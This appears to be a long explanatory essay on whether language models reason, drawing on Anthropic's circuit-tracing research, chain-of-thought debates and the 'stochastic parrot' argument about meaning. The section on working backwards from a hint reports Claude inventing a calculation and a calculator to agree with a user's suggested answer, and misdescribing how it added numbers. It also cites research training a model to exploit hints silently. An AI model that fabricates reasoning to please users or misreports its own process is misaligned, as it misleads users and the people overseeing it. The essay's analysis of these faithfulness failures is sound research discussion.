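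Her argument reached a wider audience in April 2025 through Mims's Wall Street Journal column, *We Now Know How AI ‘Thinks’—and It’s Barely Thinking at All*. Mims added the example of a network that Keyon Vafa of Harvard and his colleagues had trained on driving directions in Manhattan. The network gave usable directions 99% of the time, although its internal map had routes that ran over Central Park. When the researchers blocked 1% of the roads, its performance fell sharply.

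Neither Mitchell nor Mims discusses Claude's addition, and a network trained on one game or one city may not tell us much about a general language model. But they suggest a good test, which is whether Claude's method also works on longer numbers. Column addition works for numbers of any length because it repeats the same step. Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude's method on two-digit numbers, which doesn't show how far it extends.

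Batson doesn't claim that Claude uses the school method or anything like it. He told Frazier and colleagues that he wanted to understand how general a model's heuristics are, a question close to Mitchell's. On What's Your Problem? he compared what models do to "system one", psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking. Even in addition, he said, only the last digit was precise, and the rest was like his own guess that the answer is probably around a hundred.

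He also wondered how far people had been misled by a "Russellian obsession with logic", the idea that logical argument is the highest form of thought. In his experience, doing mathematics often means staring into space and holding ideas against each other until they fit. Batson and his critics therefore agree more than their language suggests about how models work internally, but he is more optimistic about what trained intuition can do.

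### What fits into one forward pass

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and information moves through them in one direction. A step that depends on the result of another has to happen in a later layer. A model may store two facts and still be unable to combine them, because the lookup that must come first happens in a later layer than the one that depends on it.

Batson gave the Stanford class the example of asking for the birthday of the father of the star of a 1921 film. A model might be able to do each lookup separately but not all of them in a row. Having copies of the same operation in several layers helps, and he said the team does see this redundancy.

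The limit also helps to explain why Claude adds along parallel paths. Batson asked the class to imagine a model adding 100 numbers. Adding them one at a time would take about 100 layers. But the model could add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only

$$\lceil \log_2 100 \rceil = 7$$

rounds. With so few layers available, it makes sense for a model to do many things at once and combine the results at the end.

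Writing down intermediate answers relaxes this limit. Once the father's name is in the text, the next forward pass can start from it and use all its layers for the next step. Batson described a case where this seemed to matter. When his team asked Claude for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that Karpathy hadn't written. When someone asked whether it was sure, it took the answer back. By then both the author and the title were in the text, so the model could compare them early in the pass.

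AI companies now train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In June 2025 researchers at Apple challenged the idea that this is reasoning. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported a "complete accuracy collapse" on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles became complex enough. The American Spectator's *The Thinking Machines That Weren’t* presented the paper as a threat to describing such models in terms of thought.

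The dispute was still going a year later, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the Apple results wrong and blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Tal Linzen, whose lab at New York University published results similar to Apple's, said a system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning.

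Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks that Apple exposed a limit on how many steps the models had learned to follow, and that newer models have raised that limit, though unevenly. All the researchers Quanta interviewed accepted that failures in some models may not carry over to the latest ones. The 2025 collapse is therefore weak evidence about what current models can do, but how they do it is still an open question.

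Kambhampati's own view is related to the copying view but more sophisticated. He suspects that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He compares the written steps to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, and thinks it hardly matters what the words are.

His lab found in 2025 that replacing a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones didn't harm its performance on a formal reasoning task. This counts against the idea that models use the text as a notepad, since errors in the notes should lead to errors in the answer. Batson's circuits can't settle the question because they describe single forward passes on short prompts, not long chains of thought.

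### The ten-year test

When the host of What's Your Problem? brought up the argument that models can't be truly creative because they only interpolate existing data, Batson proposed to wait and see. He said in June 2025 that if ten years passed without anything good, the sceptics would have been right.

Less than one year later, in May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Some AI systems for mathematics use Lean, a program that checks proofs, to guide and verify their work. When Quanta asked whether the OpenAI model had used Lean, Bubeck replied that the model reasons as a human would, and that humans don't use Lean when they reason.

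The model can't have copied the disproof, because nobody had found one before. The sceptics who expected nothing new from these systems were wrong, but Kambhampati was not one of them. He doesn't deny that the models work, and he told Quanta "We are in wondrous times" when asked about the result. A new proof can combine known techniques, and a model might find the right combination through approximate retrieval, something closer to deduction, or a mixture of the two.

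The public record of the proof does little to decide between these. OpenAI released only a summary of the model's chain of thought, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. Even the raw text would show only what the model wrote, and Batson's team had to look inside Claude to find out how it added two numbers.

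## Whether this counts as genuine reasoning

People set different standards for "genuine reasoning", so someone can accept everything Batson's team reported about rhymes and sums and still deny that Claude reasons. Some require only that a system work out intermediate results that cause its answer. Others also require the steps to depend on the evidence rather than on a conclusion picked in advance. Some expect a coherent point of view behind the answers, and some hold that reasoning in words requires understanding what the words mean.

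Batson's evidence mainly concerns intermediate results. Swapping Texas for California showed that a result Claude never wrote down was causing its answer. Claude reasons in this minimal sense, at least in the cases the team has tested.

The minimal sense also covers cases where an intermediate step helps to cause the answer without much visible support from the evidence, as a medical example from Lindsey and colleagues shows. A 45-year-old man has been tired and breathless for a month, and his ankles are slightly swollen. Claude had to pick one more symptom to ask about and chose chest pain. Features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, both pushed Claude towards that choice. The heart failure features drew on the swollen ankles, which makes sense, but the acute coronary syndrome features drew only weakly on any of the man's symptoms.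 Chest pain is an excellent symptom to ask about because it helps to tell the two conditions apart, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude chose it for that reason.

### Working backwards from a hint

The team found a clearer failure when it compared Claude's written solutions with its internal computation. In one problem, Claude needed the square root of 0.64 and wrote out its steps. In this case, though, the attribution graph showed that it did find the answer by taking the square root of 64.

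Another problem needed the cosine of 23423, which Claude can't work out directly. Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none. The researchers saw no sign of calculation and concluded that Claude was guessing, though they couldn't rule out computation that their method missed. For example, Claude might have favoured certain digits because the cosine of a random angle is most often close to 1 or −1.

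The researchers then gave Claude a hint. The problem involved multiplying the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked it out by hand and gotten 4. Claude's written solution gave the cosine as 0.8, multiplied it by 5, and agreed with the user. Internally, Claude had worked backward, dividing the 4 from the hint by 5 and presenting the resulting 0.8 as the cosine. The true value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees.

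When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Claude moved away from 0.8. When they changed the number in the hint, Claude's solution ended at the new number. In the square-root problem, Claude still got the right result when they varied the suggested answer, though with some second-guessing. At Stanford, Batson stressed that nobody could tell the two cases apart by reading the written explanations, since both "look like it's doing math".

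The backward circuit easily meets the minimal standard for reasoning because it computes an intermediate result and uses it. Lindsey and colleagues cite it as a sign of planning, since Claude works back from a goal. But the circuit fails the stricter standard because its steps depend on the answer they are supposed to establish.

The hint is evidence too. If you can't compute a cosine and someone tells you they got 4, 4 is a sensible guess. Batson said that using the hint would have made sense in the first stage of training, when it would have helped the model guess the next token. But Claude was wrong to invent a calculation that appears to confirm the answer independently, because a user who asks for a check doesn't want that.

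A student asked Batson what decides whether Claude does the mathematics or follows the hint. He suspected that both strategies run at once and that the more confident one "shouts louder". When Claude has no value for the cosine, only the hint is left. But he said the team hadn't established this, partly because its graphs didn't explain attention.

The team has since begun to fill that gap. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) broke down the scores that determine what each attention head attends to. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865. Features for "correct answer" led certain heads to attend to 1945. To test this, the researchers weakened those features on 1945, added them to a wrong option, and tracked how Claude's answer changed. This kind of tool could show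 why Claude attends to a hint.

The cosine problem is a single, somewhat artificial case, and the researchers had a good idea of what they would find. It shows that Claude can reason backwards to please a user, but not how often it does. Other work shows that training can make a model do this almost all the time. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, trained a small Gemma model to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions without admitting it. The model got 98% of the questions right with hints and 38% without, and it never mentioned a hint in its written reasoning.

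### An account that doesn't match the process

Claude also misdescribes how it reaches correct answers. For example, it added 36 and 59 without carrying, then described the standard method of carrying the 1.

The host of What's Your Problem? called Claude's explanation of how it had added the numbers a lie. Batson thought it was "less malicious than lying". In his view, Claude didn't know how it had done the addition and confabulated a plausible account.

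Batson traced the gap between how a model explains addition and how it adds to training. A model learns to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying the 1. It learns to add separately, as training adjusts its parts until the answers are right. Nothing in this links the explanation to the method. He said that knowing what a person would probably write next is not the same as knowing what it would have taken to come up with it. The training text also contains no examples of a model accurately reporting its own workings.

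Batson added that people confabulate all the time. The host gave the example of someone who holds a belief because their group does, then makes up a rational argument for it when asked. If giving a false account of our own thinking meant that we weren't reasoning, few of us would count as reasoning. So Claude's false claim that it carried the 1 doesn't show that its addition isn't reasoning. It does show that Claude's explanation is poor evidence of how it adds, and that a model's written steps aren't enough to prove that it reasons. Batson didn't use the comparison to excuse models, and said he wouldn't want them to have all of people's foibles, only faster.

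Researchers disagree about how much a written chain of thought can reveal. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating it as a sufficient explanation and recommends checking it against the model's internals. About a quarter of the papers it reviewed explicitly treated chains of thought as a way to interpret models. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that common tests are too strict. These tests count an explanation as unfaithful if a hint changed the model's answer and the model didn't mention the hint. But a model computes many things in parallel, so any step-by-step account has to leave something out.

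This is a fair defence of an incomplete explanation. It could excuse Claude for not mentioning that it also roughly estimated the sum. But it doesn't excuse Claude for saying it carried the 1, which belongs to a different method, or for its explanation in the cosine case, where the written steps run in the opposite direction to the real ones.

Batson suggested that developers might train models to describe their internal processes more accurately, using cases where researchers already know the answer from looking inside the model. Developers would still need to look inside to check whether the training had worked, since asking the model would only produce another report. In November 2026 Quanta Magazine described research that injects "thoughts" into models to map their capacity for introspection.

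At Stanford, Batson introduced the cosine case by saying that "sometimes the model is lying to you". In The New Yorker in February 2026, he was more careful and said it is unclear what lying means for a simulator. A liar believes one thing and says another, so calling Claude a liar assumes that it has a belief of its own, separate from the text it produces.

### "It's a book!"

According to MIT Technology Review in January 2026, Batson's team found that Claude uses different mechanisms to say that bananas are yellow and to confirm that the statement "bananas are yellow" is true. One part of the model supplies the colour, and another judges the statement. The experiment suggests that a model may not use the same knowledge for two tasks, even when both concern the same fact.

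If the two parts ever disagree, the question of which one expresses what Claude really thinks may have no answer. Batson gave "It's a book!" as the answer to a similar question, what a book really thinks when it names pizza as the best food on one page and pasta on another.

Other examples from his team are consistent with this. Claude declines questions by default, and features for familiar names switch that default off. It can therefore recognise a name and stop declining even when it has nothing accurate to say. Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't recognise Batson's name and refused to speculate about his papers. When the researchers suppressed the features for an unknown name and strengthened those for a known answer, it answered that he was famous for the nonexistent "Batson principle". The intervention changed the model's apparent confidence without giving it any information about him.

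Batson also showed the Stanford class an answer that contradicted itself without any intervention. On 29 February 2024, someone asked Claude what day tomorrow would be. Claude said 1 March, denied that 2024 was a leap year, and then correctly gave 2028 as the next leap year after 2024.

This is Batson's largest concession to the sceptics, because it means a question about what Claude thinks may have no single answer. People contradict themselves too, but we usually expect them to notice and to care which of their statements is right. If a model judges a claim separately from recalling the fact, there is less to keep the two consistent.

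The book comparison goes too far in one respect, because a book can't work anything out. Replacing "Texas" with "California" on one page won't change the capital named on the next, whereas Claude computes a new answer when researchers change an intermediate result. A system could therefore reason in the minimal sense without having a settled view of its own, and the banana experiment suggests that Claude sometimes reasons without one.

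### Form and meaning

The original "stochastic parrot" argument is about meaning. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Shmitchell (2021) start from the view that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. A language model trains only on the forms. Bender et al. describe the model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

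Bender and colleagues also explain why the output seems meaningful anyway. When people talk, each builds a picture of what the other knows and intends, and uses it to interpret the words. They argue that readers do the same with a model's text out of habit, and so supply its coherence themselves. In their view, the model has no intention to communicate, and no model of the world or of the reader's state of mind.

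Batson took the parrot label to mean that a model is a noisy copy of its training data, and his experiments are good evidence against that. They don't answer the argument about meaning, because a system can produce new sentences by stitching linguistic forms together without knowing what they mean. Someone could learn from millions of pages how the symbols of an unknown language combine, well enough to complete new sentences correctly. That person would have done more than memorise the pages, but might still have no idea what any of the symbols refer to. A critic can describe the Texas features in the same way, as connections between symbols.

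Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna restated the argument in *The AI Con*, published in May 2025. They call language models "synthetic text extruding machines", which force collections of text through complicated machinery to make something that looks like communication but has no thinking mind behind it. The book came out too soon after the Anthropic papers to discuss them, and the 2021 paper predates them by four years. Both address the general claim that models understand language, not Batson's evidence.

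That evidence does bear on one part of their argument, because whether a model's text draws on "any model of the world" depends partly on what is inside the model, which researchers can investigate. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three prompts share almost no tokens, yet many of the same features were active in the middle of the network, including ones for smallness and for opposites. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", Claude gave a word for "small" in each language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared a larger proportion of its features between languages than a smaller model did, though English kept a privileged role.

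Features that stay the same when all the words change are not tied to particular forms. The earlier Golden Gate Bridge feature was also active for photographs, so the claim that models train only on linguistic form no longer describes every system. Bender and colleagues could reply that a concept shared by three languages is still only a pattern in how people use words, and that none of this gives Claude an intention to communicate.

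Several philosophers and cognitive scientists think the first of these replies sets too high a standard. Piantadosi and Hill argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. We understand "postage stamp" largely through its connections to letters, money and governments, and a model could represent those connections too. On this view, linking Texas to Dallas, Austin and capitals is part of understanding what "Texas" means, so the experiments that alter those links are evidence about meaning.

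Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a model's words might refer to things in the same way that people's names for distant historical figures do. Most people who use such a name never met the person, but it still refers because they learned it from a community whose use of the name leads back to that person. A model's training text comes from such a community too. If they are right, a model doesn't need senses to talk about Texas, and looking inside the model may not settle whether it does.

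The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) draw directly on the kind of research Batson does. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, they argue that understanding partly consists in seeing connections. A feature connects the different appearances of one thing, and a circuit can connect many facts through one principle. They also stress that models run many dissimilar mechanisms side by side, which makes any such understanding very unlike ours.

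These are good reasons to doubt that training on text rules out meaning, but they don't fully refute Bender and colleagues, because the two sides disagree about what meaning is. If meaning requires an intention to share something with a listener, a web of well-connected concepts is not enough, however accurately researchers map it.

### "Word guessing" and the dispute over mental words

In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models don't understand anything and only make statistically informed guesses about the next word. Kelsey Piper (2026), in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, called such descriptions "highbrow misinformation" because they sound technical but leave readers with the wrong idea. Piper asked GPT-2, an old model that was never trained to follow instructions, who was president in 1880, and it continued the sentence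 with invented political history. Today's chatbots answer the question because companies give them that training. While Piper was writing the column, Claude was modifying a video game, and it diagnosed and fixed a crash from a screenshot.

Piper's defence credits almost all of the intelligent behaviour to later training, whereas Batson argues that next-word prediction itself can teach a model something like an addition table. One of Piper's readers objected that later training only shifts the predictions. That is true of the output but doesn't describe how the model produces it.

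Piper's more practical argument is that we predict Claude's behaviour best by asking what a very smart, motivated person would do. This works well for fixing a game but badly for the cosine problem, where such a person would admit to having no calculator. Neither Harper's claim nor Piper's reply deals with Anthropic's circuit research.

Rusty Foster criticised Batson by name in the newsletter Today in Tabs in February 2026. Batson had told The New Yorker, after a therapy session, that he thinks he meets the standard for general intelligence but is puzzled by his own internal mechanisms. Foster saw no reason to compare the human psyche with an algorithm that fits into 200 lines of Python. Andrej Karpathy had published a small working language model of that length. Foster also argued that a child and a machine can't work in the same way, because a child learns what a cat is from a few pictures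 and a machine needs vast numbers of them.

The 200 lines specify how to train and run a model, but they don't contain what a large model has learned, which is what Batson studies. The point about cats is stronger. It counts against any suggestion that people and models learn alike, though two systems can learn differently and still both compute intermediate results. Foster also misses Batson's point that failing to understand your own workings doesn't show that you lack intelligence.

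Foster's wider complaint is that words like "dumbfounded", which The New Yorker used to describe Claude, blur the line between people and things and so make it easier to treat people as things. Aether Mug's *There Is Thinking and There Is Thinking and There Is Thinking* describes a milder version of this worry from a Hacker News discussion. One commenter thought that describing models in mental terms might be a harmless metaphor among computer scientists but would mislead the public. Others wanted to invent new verbs instead.

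Some of the terms in Anthropic's research are easier to defend than others. "Planning" has a fairly clear causal test, as the work on couplets showed. Lindsey and colleagues call the cosine case "motivated reasoning", which suggests that Claude wants to agree with the user. Their experiments show that the answer depends on the hint, but they write that they don't know why the model attends to it. A plainer phrase such as "working backwards from the hint" would describe everything they found.

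Hossenfelder, DeLong and Nanda responded to the Anthropic research, but they argued about how Claude works or how well the method can reveal it, and did not address the argument about meaning.

Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its interpretability research, told Time in March 2025 that some people believe models understand just as people do, while others see them as fancy autocomplete, and that the two groups lack "productive language" for their disagreement. He thinks they fundamentally want to ask how models do what they do, and he hopes that more specific claims about mechanism will make the debate less polarised.

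This is good advice for much of the dispute. Two of the disputed questions are about mechanism: whether an intermediate result causes an answer, and whether a model works forwards from the problem or backwards from a hint. Experiments have answered both in particular cases. The banana experiment replaced a question about what Claude believes with a better one about which parts of Claude produce which answers.

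Olah's proposal only partly addresses the question of meaning. Someone who thinks meaning lies in the relations between concepts can look for those relations inside a model. But Bender and colleagues hold that meaning also depends on people intending to communicate with each other. They could accept a complete and accurate map of Claude's circuits and still say it shows only how the machine arranges linguistic forms.
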